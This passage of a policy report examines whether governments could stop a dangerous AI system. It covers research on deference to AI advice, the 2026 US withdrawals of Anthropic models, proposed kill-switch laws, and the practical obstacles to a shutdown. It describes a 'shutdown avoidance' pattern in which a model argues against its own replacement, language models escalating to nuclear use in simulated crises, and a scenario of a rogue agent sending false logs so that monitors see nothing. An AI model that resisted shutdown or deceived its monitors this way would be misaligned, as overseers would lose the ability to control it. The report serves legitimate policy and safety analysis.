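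People moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The estimated rate was 19 per cent among the least familiar, 29 per cent in the middle of the range, and 22 per cent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn explain that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident, and people who know more have learned where it fails. A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months may well be near the middle of the range.

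The effect is modest, since even at the peak people kept their first answer about seven times in ten. These figures measure deference rather than error, because the advice was sometimes right. Participants deferred most often to a well-tested human analyst, and they preferred the AI only when both advisers were still in training. For each of the five practice rounds a participant had got right, the chance of giving way to the AI fell by about one percentage point. An official who has never practised recognising a loss of control would lack that source of confidence.

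Horowitz and Kahn point out that fairly junior military staff, not White House elites, would do this kind of task. The study is therefore a better guide to how staff in a warning centre would behave than to how a president would.

People can defer to machine advice even when the stakes are high. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation of decisions to kill. They reversed their identifications in response to an AI agent's disagreement, even though the agent disagreed at random and so gave them no information.

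Other research has found distrust of machine advisers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study from 2025, participants considered a moral dilemma with advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following the advice blindly. However, these are participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and the accounts given by the pilots who shut down their engines did not match what they had done.

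The two sets of findings may be compatible. People seem more willing to accept a machine's identification of an aircraft or a fighter than its advice about what to do. If so, a leader would resist an AI adviser that recommended against a shutdown much more than one that summarised the suspect system's logs as normal, although accepting either message would lead the leader to wait.

Christopher Whyte, a researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University, has studied people similar to the officials who would handle an AI emergency. In *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (Whyte, 2025), he put emergency management and homeland security professionals through a simulated crisis in which a foreign government was interfering in an election. His school, the VCU Wilder School, reports almost 700 participants in the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia, although the paper describes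 them as coming from across the United States. Some participants faced human hackers, others faced hackers with AI assistance, and the rest learned that an AI program was running the whole campaign.

Professionals who faced the AI-run campaign hesitated more, doubted their training and asked for more intelligence. Experience and education affected how people responded to hackers with AI assistance, but made no difference when an AI program was in charge. A small group who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely reacted in the opposite way, taking risks and acting against their training.

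This experiment suggests that officials may ask for more information because the threat is an AI system, at a time when waiting could be harmful. The VCU account gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much delay this might cause. AI was the attacker in the experiment, not the adviser, so the result does not show that AI advice makes officials timid.

People can scrutinize a machine less when they believe a human is also involved. *Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) describes two earlier experiments on cyber conflict in which technical expertise helped people judge how useful and credible an input was. This benefit shrank when they believed that a human was involved as well as an AI system, and they became willing to act on less information. Similarly, if a briefing includes a note that an analyst has reviewed the AI summary, the experts in a leader's office could scrutinize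 the summary less, even if the analyst only skimmed it.

### Language models as advisers

The charity and flattery studies above leave it unclear how much language models sway people's decisions. For a shutdown, it matters more whether a model gives fair advice about AI.

Language models appear to favour AI when giving everyday advice. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models for open-ended advice on investments, courses of study, careers and start-ups. Most of the lists included AI, usually in first place. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the predicted salary by about 10 per cent.

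A model that misjudges salaries could still judge an emergency correctly. A bias of that size in the estimated cost of a shutdown would also do little harm, because raising the cost of a needless shutdown from 10 to 11 in the earlier example moves the action threshold only from 1 to 1.1 per cent. The finding is more worrying if the same preference makes a model less likely to flag an AI system as dangerous, but the study did not test this.

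*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a form of biased advice it calls "shutdown avoidance". When a user is considering shutting down, replacing or scaling back an AI system, whether the model itself or another tool, the model argues against the change by citing transition risks, money already spent or the loss of institutional memory. A well-behaved model would assess the decision on its merits and offer to help with the transition.

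The definition shows why this behaviour would be hard to catch, though it is not evidence that models behave this way with real users. Every one of those objections might be true in a government that had relied on a system for years, so no leader could detect the bias from a single answer. Testers might detect it by comparing a model's advice on shutting down an AI system with its advice on shutting down a non-AI system whose loss would be equally disruptive.

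People respond when a machine objects to being switched off. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people interacted with a robot and could then choose to switch it off. They were more inclined to leave it on if it objected, even when its manner had not been friendly. They hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine throughout and then objected, which the researchers had not expected. Leaving the robot on did no harm, so the experiment cannot show whether an objection would still sway people when lives were at risk.

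There is also some evidence that people keep making an AI system's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a set of three experiments from 2023, people classified items with help from a biased AI system and then without it. In the third experiment, they made no fewer errors without the help than with it. The bias also spread to evenly balanced items that had no clear answer. The researchers suggest that people had learned a new and mistaken rule from the AI, and were not simply out of practice.

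If officials learn the same way, switching off an AI adviser before an important decision would not give a leader a fresh view, because her staff would still apply the rules they had learned from it. She would need to hear from someone who had not been using it. The experiments tested people on a simple sorting task over a short period, and an expert with years of earlier experience might resist the bias better.

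### Leaders in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, against one another and against copies of themselves. Both sides made nuclear threats in 95 per cent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents made its choices more extreme. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions the game offered.

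One of the models, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Newer models have since replaced all three in the study, and the exact figures may no longer hold. But a government that tests an AI adviser only without time pressure could misjudge how it will behave when a leader has an hour to decide.

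This aggression could affect advice about a shutdown in either direction. A government that stops a military AI system during a confrontation gives up an advantage, and these models never gave one up voluntarily. But stopping a rogue system is itself forceful, so an aggressive adviser might recommend it sooner than a cautious one. Payne's models also made the decisions themselves, with no human leader to persuade. He cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

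Human players sometimes want to hand over the decision too. In a 580-player war game that the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues described in 2023, the threat of hackers disabling a side's nuclear command system encouraged players to delegate the launch decision in advance or automate it. They feared losing the power to retaliate, and no machine had advised them to hand over the decision. The result shows that people will give up control of a grave decision if they think their orders may not get through.

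Four exercises that RAND ran in 2025 come closest to testing how national leaders would respond to a loss of control over AI. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, some very senior, and the rest were analysts. They played members of the National Security Council advising the president, so even in these exercises nobody made the final decision. In the first half, a cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer systems.

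In every run, players wanted to shut down the systems that might be infected, including robots, vehicles and the controls of water and power supplies, but they doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most at risk, whether anyone could stop them selectively, or what else would fail as a result. They asked for a list of infrastructure to unplug and a way to coordinate with the companies that made and ran the machines. Some wanted physical shutdown switches built into the equipment, in case the software was already compromised. Their ideas for attacking the AI agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

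Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. A leader with a low action threshold should do the same, because she does not need to know whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI system is responsible before taking a step that would help in all three cases.

The RAND exercises suggest that even a leader who is willing to order a shutdown could lack the practical authority to have it carried out. But the scenario made it easy to be willing, because people had already died and a human expert briefed the players on the facts. The players never had to act when an AI's summary indicated that nothing was wrong.

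European officials found it harder to decide. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. This was misuse rather than loss of control, but the officials faced a similar choice about whether to act against a model. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They had no reliable way to assess the model independently and depended on what its developer chose to tell them.

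In the scenario, the officials' government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a company the state regarded as a strategic asset. In the second half of the exercise, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which greatly reduced the officials' leverage.

The American players were more willing to act than the European ones, perhaps because the danger they faced was more obvious and the dangerous system was not their own government's project. This is only a guess, since the scenarios, countries and mix of players all differed, but it fits the laboratory finding that people respond well to alarms and badly to dangers they have to notice for themselves.

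### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which officials decide whether to stop one AI system while another advises them. The students in Skitka's experiment had to decide whether to shut down a reactor, not an AI system. RAND's players faced an AI emergency, but a human expert briefed them. The subjects who took advice from AI were identifying aircraft or weighing moral dilemmas.

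Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Each official would receive the same raw reports about a suspect AI system, and a careful reader could tell from one of them that the system was out of control. Some officials would also get a summary written by human staff, and others one written by an AI adviser. Half of the summaries of each kind would mention the crucial report and half would omit it. Human staff also miss things, so a comparison in which only the AI summaries had omissions would be biased against the AI adviser. The experimenters would record who ordered a shutdown, how long it took, and who opened the raw reports. They would also need cases with a harmless system, to count needless shutdowns.

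An experiment would need a manageable number of officials. If 70 per cent of one group ordered a shutdown and 40 per cent of another did, it would need about 42 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, or 168 people for four groups. RAND's four exercises included only 17 officials, but Whyte recruited far more than 168 professionals.

Participants would have to decide individually, because a group that decides together provides only one result. Girven, who writes about RAND's series of AI crisis exercises, counts 52 sessions in a year and more than 1,400 hours of play. If each session ended in a single group decision, the year would yield only 52 data points. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* already describes a suitable scenario, in which players receive ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory.

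A two-hour session could not reproduce years of dependence. Researchers could get closer by first giving officials several weeks of routine work with an AI adviser that performs it well, and then presenting the emergency. For half of the officials, the suspect system could be the one they had been using, so ordering the shutdown would mean doing the rest of their work without it.

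## What happened in 2026 when the US government ordered AI models withdrawn?

In 2026 the US government twice ordered the withdrawal of Anthropic models that people were already using, so there is some evidence from outside the laboratory. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon took about seven months to remove it. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer the same evening.

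Neither order was a response to a loss of control, and nobody has reported that an AI adviser influenced either decision. The two cases are useful mainly as evidence of how willing leaders were to give up a system people relied on and how long their orders took to carry out.

### The dispute over Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a mostly undisputed account of the background. Anthropic's terms for military use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare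 reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official also objected on practical grounds that the two prohibitions left a large grey area, and that the military could not negotiate every doubtful case with the company or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one.

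On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

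Trump announced his order about an hour before the deadline. Most agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but the Pentagon had six months to phase it out (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Soon after the deadline, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, even if it had nothing to do with the military (quoted in Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic replied that federal law did not allow so wide a ban and that the designation was "legally unsound" (The Nightly, *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*).

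Anthropic had to keep Claude running for the government during the phase-out, the opposite of what a shutdown order would require. Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period. Amodei had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Seven months of removal

The United States attacked Iran the next day. The military used Claude in the operation for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Quartz. Central Command, the military headquarters in charge, declined to say which systems it had used. If the report is right, this use did not defy the president's order, which gave the military six months to comply.

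Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has described how its leaders discovered their dependence on Claude. After American forces captured Maduro in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a contractor that supplied Claude to the military, whether the raid had involved Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a possible threat to the Pentagon's access. On a podcast quoted in Ma (2026), *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, he said he had imagined the software going down or refusing a request in the middle of the next operation. He told Hegseth, and the leadership was shocked to be "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

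Michael told this story a week after the order, when he had a decision to defend. The discovery cannot have started the dispute, because the argument about restrictions began months before the raid. His fear of a refusal had some basis, since Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, while the military had its own version, whose monitoring software could not block anything.

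By Michael's account, dependence on Claude made the Pentagon's leaders keener to act, because they worried that somebody else might take it away and so wanted other suppliers. The argument that stopping gets harder as dependence grows implies the opposite, that leaders will hesitate to give up a system they rely on. The Pentagon's leaders could also postpone most of the disruption. Two weeks before the order, the official who spoke to Axios had said that any break would require "an orderly replacement", and the six months allowed time for one.

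Many people lower in the hierarchy did not want to give Claude up. In a Reuters report published by Air Force Times, Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors said it was better than the alternatives. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" its replacement because they were still building automated workflows with it. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle within the six months. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this."

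Part of the delay was technical. Palantir's Maven system, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, contained workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir had to switch to another model and rebuild some of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Meanwhile, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the tools in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

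The work went faster than Saunders had feared. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Another official at the same conference still paid for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. That official mainly blamed the government's platform, which did not allow users to build agents or connect the AI to their email.

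On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), an article from the South Korean outlet iNews24. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took about five weeks longer because so many of its systems contained Claude.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company challenged him in two courts. A federal court in San Francisco suspended one designation on 26 March, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026). On 27 August the court ruled for the company on most of its claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to respond first. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, and it had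 since backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could access its models after the military had installed them. The government still argued that Anthropic's growing hostility in the press meant it could not trust the company with the integrity of its models. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but not that it could impose such wide penalties.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

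For this majority, the danger was that a model might stop at the wrong moment, which is a sensible worry in a battle. But a government that acts on that worry will want systems that no outsider can switch off, and those systems could be harder to stop if they became dangerous.

The litigation did not bring Claude back to the Pentagon. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, partly because the country was at war, and the removal continued. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* summary. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish a contractor that fell out of favour (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in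 Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

### One day in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and had heard no objection.

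On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and could lose money by raising the alarm, which was a reason to take its warning seriously. But Amazon may not have volunteered the warning, because a source told Politico that the government had asked for its view of the new model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

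Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. The models were still up when the deadline passed.

The formal directive arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

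The directive left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. An emergency order aimed at only some users could easily end up cutting off everyone too, because a company that cannot tell which users the order covers has to either cut off all of them or disobey.

Anthropic did not act on the telephone call, but it carried out the written directive in less than five hours. The government therefore had the practical authority to get a commercial model withdrawn in an evening, once it used a legal power. But it took most of a day after Amazon's warning to get to that point, which would have been too late for a leader with only an hour to stop a dangerous system.

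### Was the withdrawal justified?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then reluctantly issued the directive. Other officials called the directive a last resort, and Sacks denied that it was connected to the Pentagon dispute. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the flaw or paused access.

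Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood the report. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the demonstration Anthropic reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company said applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who was shown the Amazon report by Anthropic, also thought the government's response was disproportionate.

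They disagreed mainly about what withdrawing Fable could prevent. The 1 per cent threshold in the earlier example depended on a very large benefit from stopping a real danger. If attackers can get the same help from other models, withdrawing one prevents very little. If the benefit is only as large as the harm from a needless shutdown, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos. If so, the benefit of withdrawal would be large. Anthropic maintained that the benefit was close to nothing for this technique.

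Later tests support Anthropic on that narrower point. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and published them more than two weeks later. On 12 June officials could not rule out that the technique would unlock something worse. Semafor reported that they also suspected a group linked to China had already used it, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

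If officials honestly thought the danger was serious, a quick withdrawal was defensible because they could reverse it. On 26 June they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and agencies. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests in ordinary programming. The suspension led to a stronger safeguard, but it is unclear whether that safeguard prevented any harm.

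The suspension also affected users abroad. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, and French politicians warned that a country could find itself "unplugged overnight". The hospitals are very unlikely to have come to depend on a model that was three days old, and Anthropic's older models remained available. The same order a year later could have done much more damage, because users might have come to depend on the model by then.

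### Why one withdrawal took so much longer

The Pentagon took 220 days to remove Claude, while Anthropic switched off the new models in less than five hours. The Pentagon's deep reliance on Claude probably explains a large part of the difference, but Trump's order also allowed six months, and nobody tried to remove Claude in a day. The 220 days were how long an orderly replacement took in wartime, with some staff stalling. A government in a hurry could have cut Claude off much sooner if it had been willing to work without it for a while.

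The February order also required far more people to act. Federal agencies, military users and contractors each had to find Claude in their own systems and remove it, whereas in June one company could withdraw both models from everyone. Anthropic could not have done this for the Pentagon, because it could not access its models once they were inside a national security system, as both sides agreed in court. An emergency order sent only to a developer might therefore leave copies running on military networks, perhaps the copies a leader would worry about most.

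The legal powers differed too. The supply chain laws govern which companies the government and its contractors may buy from. The government never published the June directive, but it probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but never one that covered every foreigner in the world. Such a directive restricts who may use a model but doesn't require the company to stop running it, so it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, which were running inside the company's own research systems.

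There was no emergency in February. The government conceded in court that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The staff who delayed wanted to keep tools they liked, saw the dispute as a political quarrel, and had little reason to think that waiting was dangerous. They might have moved much faster if Claude had been doing harm, so their delay is weak evidence that officials would resist a real emergency order. In June officials did believe there was an urgent danger, but the danger was that people might misuse the model. The model was not acting on its own.

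The warnings and arguments in both cases came from people. Amodei and Michael negotiated over Claude by email for three months, and company executives called officials about Fable. Some officials may have used AI to prepare for these conversations, but no public evidence shows that they did or that it affected their decisions.

In both cases leaders were willing to give up a useful system, but the circumstances made this easy. In February they could delay the loss for six months, and in June the government had hardly begun to use the models it was withdrawing. The choice would have been much harder if they had learned on 28 February, during the attack on Iran, that Claude itself was dangerous. They would have had to either take it away from the people choosing targets that day or leave it running.

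## Who may order an AI system stopped, and what would keep that power usable?

The two laws behind the 2026 withdrawals govern government purchasing and exports, and Congress wrote neither to stop a dangerous AI system. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a complaint by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the United States has enormous power over the most advanced models but no coherent rules on when, or by what standard, to use it. Politicians in Washington, California and Britain have proposed powers designed to stop dangerous AI systems, but none of these was law at the start of December 2026.

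### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, according to the House's official record. The draft is dated 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done, so work on the bill began before that episode became known.

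Under the bill, the secretary of homeland security would give the order, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year.

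Before acting, the secretary would have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Covered incidents would include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million of economic damage, and loss of control. The bill defines loss of control broadly, as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

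The response would have to be proportionate. The secretary could order a company to suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model producing output, or shut it down. The bill also tells the secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for such intermediate options after the June withdrawal left two models unavailable for 18 days.

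A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. A company that defied it could be fined up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company the bill covers. But the government could impose the fine only after notice and a chance for a hearing, so during the emergency the fine would only be a threat.

The words "has occurred" could prevent a justified order. In the earlier example, a leader should stop a system if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, no official could honestly determine that an incident had occurred. If courts took "determines" to mean "finds more likely than not", the law would forbid an order whenever the chance was between 1 and 50 per cent. The bill partly makes up for this by counting some early signs as incidents. Proof that a model had hidden its activity from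 a monitor would be enough, even if nobody knew how dangerous the model was.

The exclusion for testing is a bigger gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, and the company's lawyers could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government could have replied that the agents left the test when they attacked Hugging Face's computers. The bill's definition of a covered company also refers to technology the company makes available to others, so the bill may not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use.

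Congress has shown little sign of passing it. In September, John Kennedy, a Republican senator, planned a separate bill requiring developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that none of the senators with AI bills that week could say when a vote might come. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* noted on 23 November that the federal and California proposals were still not law. Federal bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

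### California and Britain

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill containing an AI kill switch in 2024. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that Newsom revived the idea on 18 September 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI. His order asked experts to consider a kill switch but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Five days later he named four advisers from universities, technology companies and past administrations (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

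California published its recommendations on 18 November. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified plans for carrying one out, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days.

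Requiring a company to refuse first protects companies that are already dealing with the problem. But someone has to decide how long a company can stay silent or argue before that counts as a refusal, and in June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic. The reporting deadline also would not help in an emergency that lasts an hour, so the warning would have to come some other way.

These are recommendations to legislators, who can propose bills when they return on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly and to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

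In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment in May 2026 that would have let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* describes the amendment as part of a wider cybersecurity bill. The government rejected the power, so it has no specific authority to order such a shutdown. In a 30 November statement published by his office, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

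### Why a valid order may still fail

Donald Trump has described stopping an AI system as simple: "We'll have a little gear. Boom." Axios, which reported the remark, explained that powerful systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

A shutdown order has to reach whoever controls the right part of the system. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes several levels at which someone could intervene, from chips and buildings to software and network connections. The organisation with technical control at each level, called the "intervention owner", may not be the model's developer. Action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building.

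Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident was coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controlled that intervention and how to reach them. They would also need a way to check the result. An AI adviser could help considerably in matching the incident to the right intervention and contact if someone had already compiled a list of owners and telephone numbers. Without that list, it might give a plausible but wrong answer.

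Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report, that neither federal nor state officials could cut the electricity to an AI system both quickly and lawfully. They place this step last in a sequence of six responses, each of which can fail.

| Response | Who has to act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or the firm using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
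| Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or has itself lost control, and a court order takes time |
| Force network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centre landlords | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
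| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the buildings that might have to be shut down are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those where companies train models.

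Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented space. Over several weeks, the agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so monitoring shows nothing. The original developer can't stop the agent because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted version.

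The AI Kill Switch Act would be little use in this case. The developer probably earns enough for the bill to cover it, but could not carry out the order. The firm might be able to, but it may well earn less than $500 million from the technology, which would put it outside the bill. Colgan and colleagues similarly complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

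The report's scenario is designed so that the earlier responses fail, and many emergencies will be easier. When a willing developer runs the only copies of a system, it can stop them in hours or less. The report acknowledges that cutting power probably won't work if a system can move to new machines faster than people can find it. It is most useful for the cases in between. It also warns that a capable system could cause several failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or by falsifying what they see. An AI adviser that summarised falsified logs would pass on the deception even if the adviser itself was working properly.

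### Wrongful and political use

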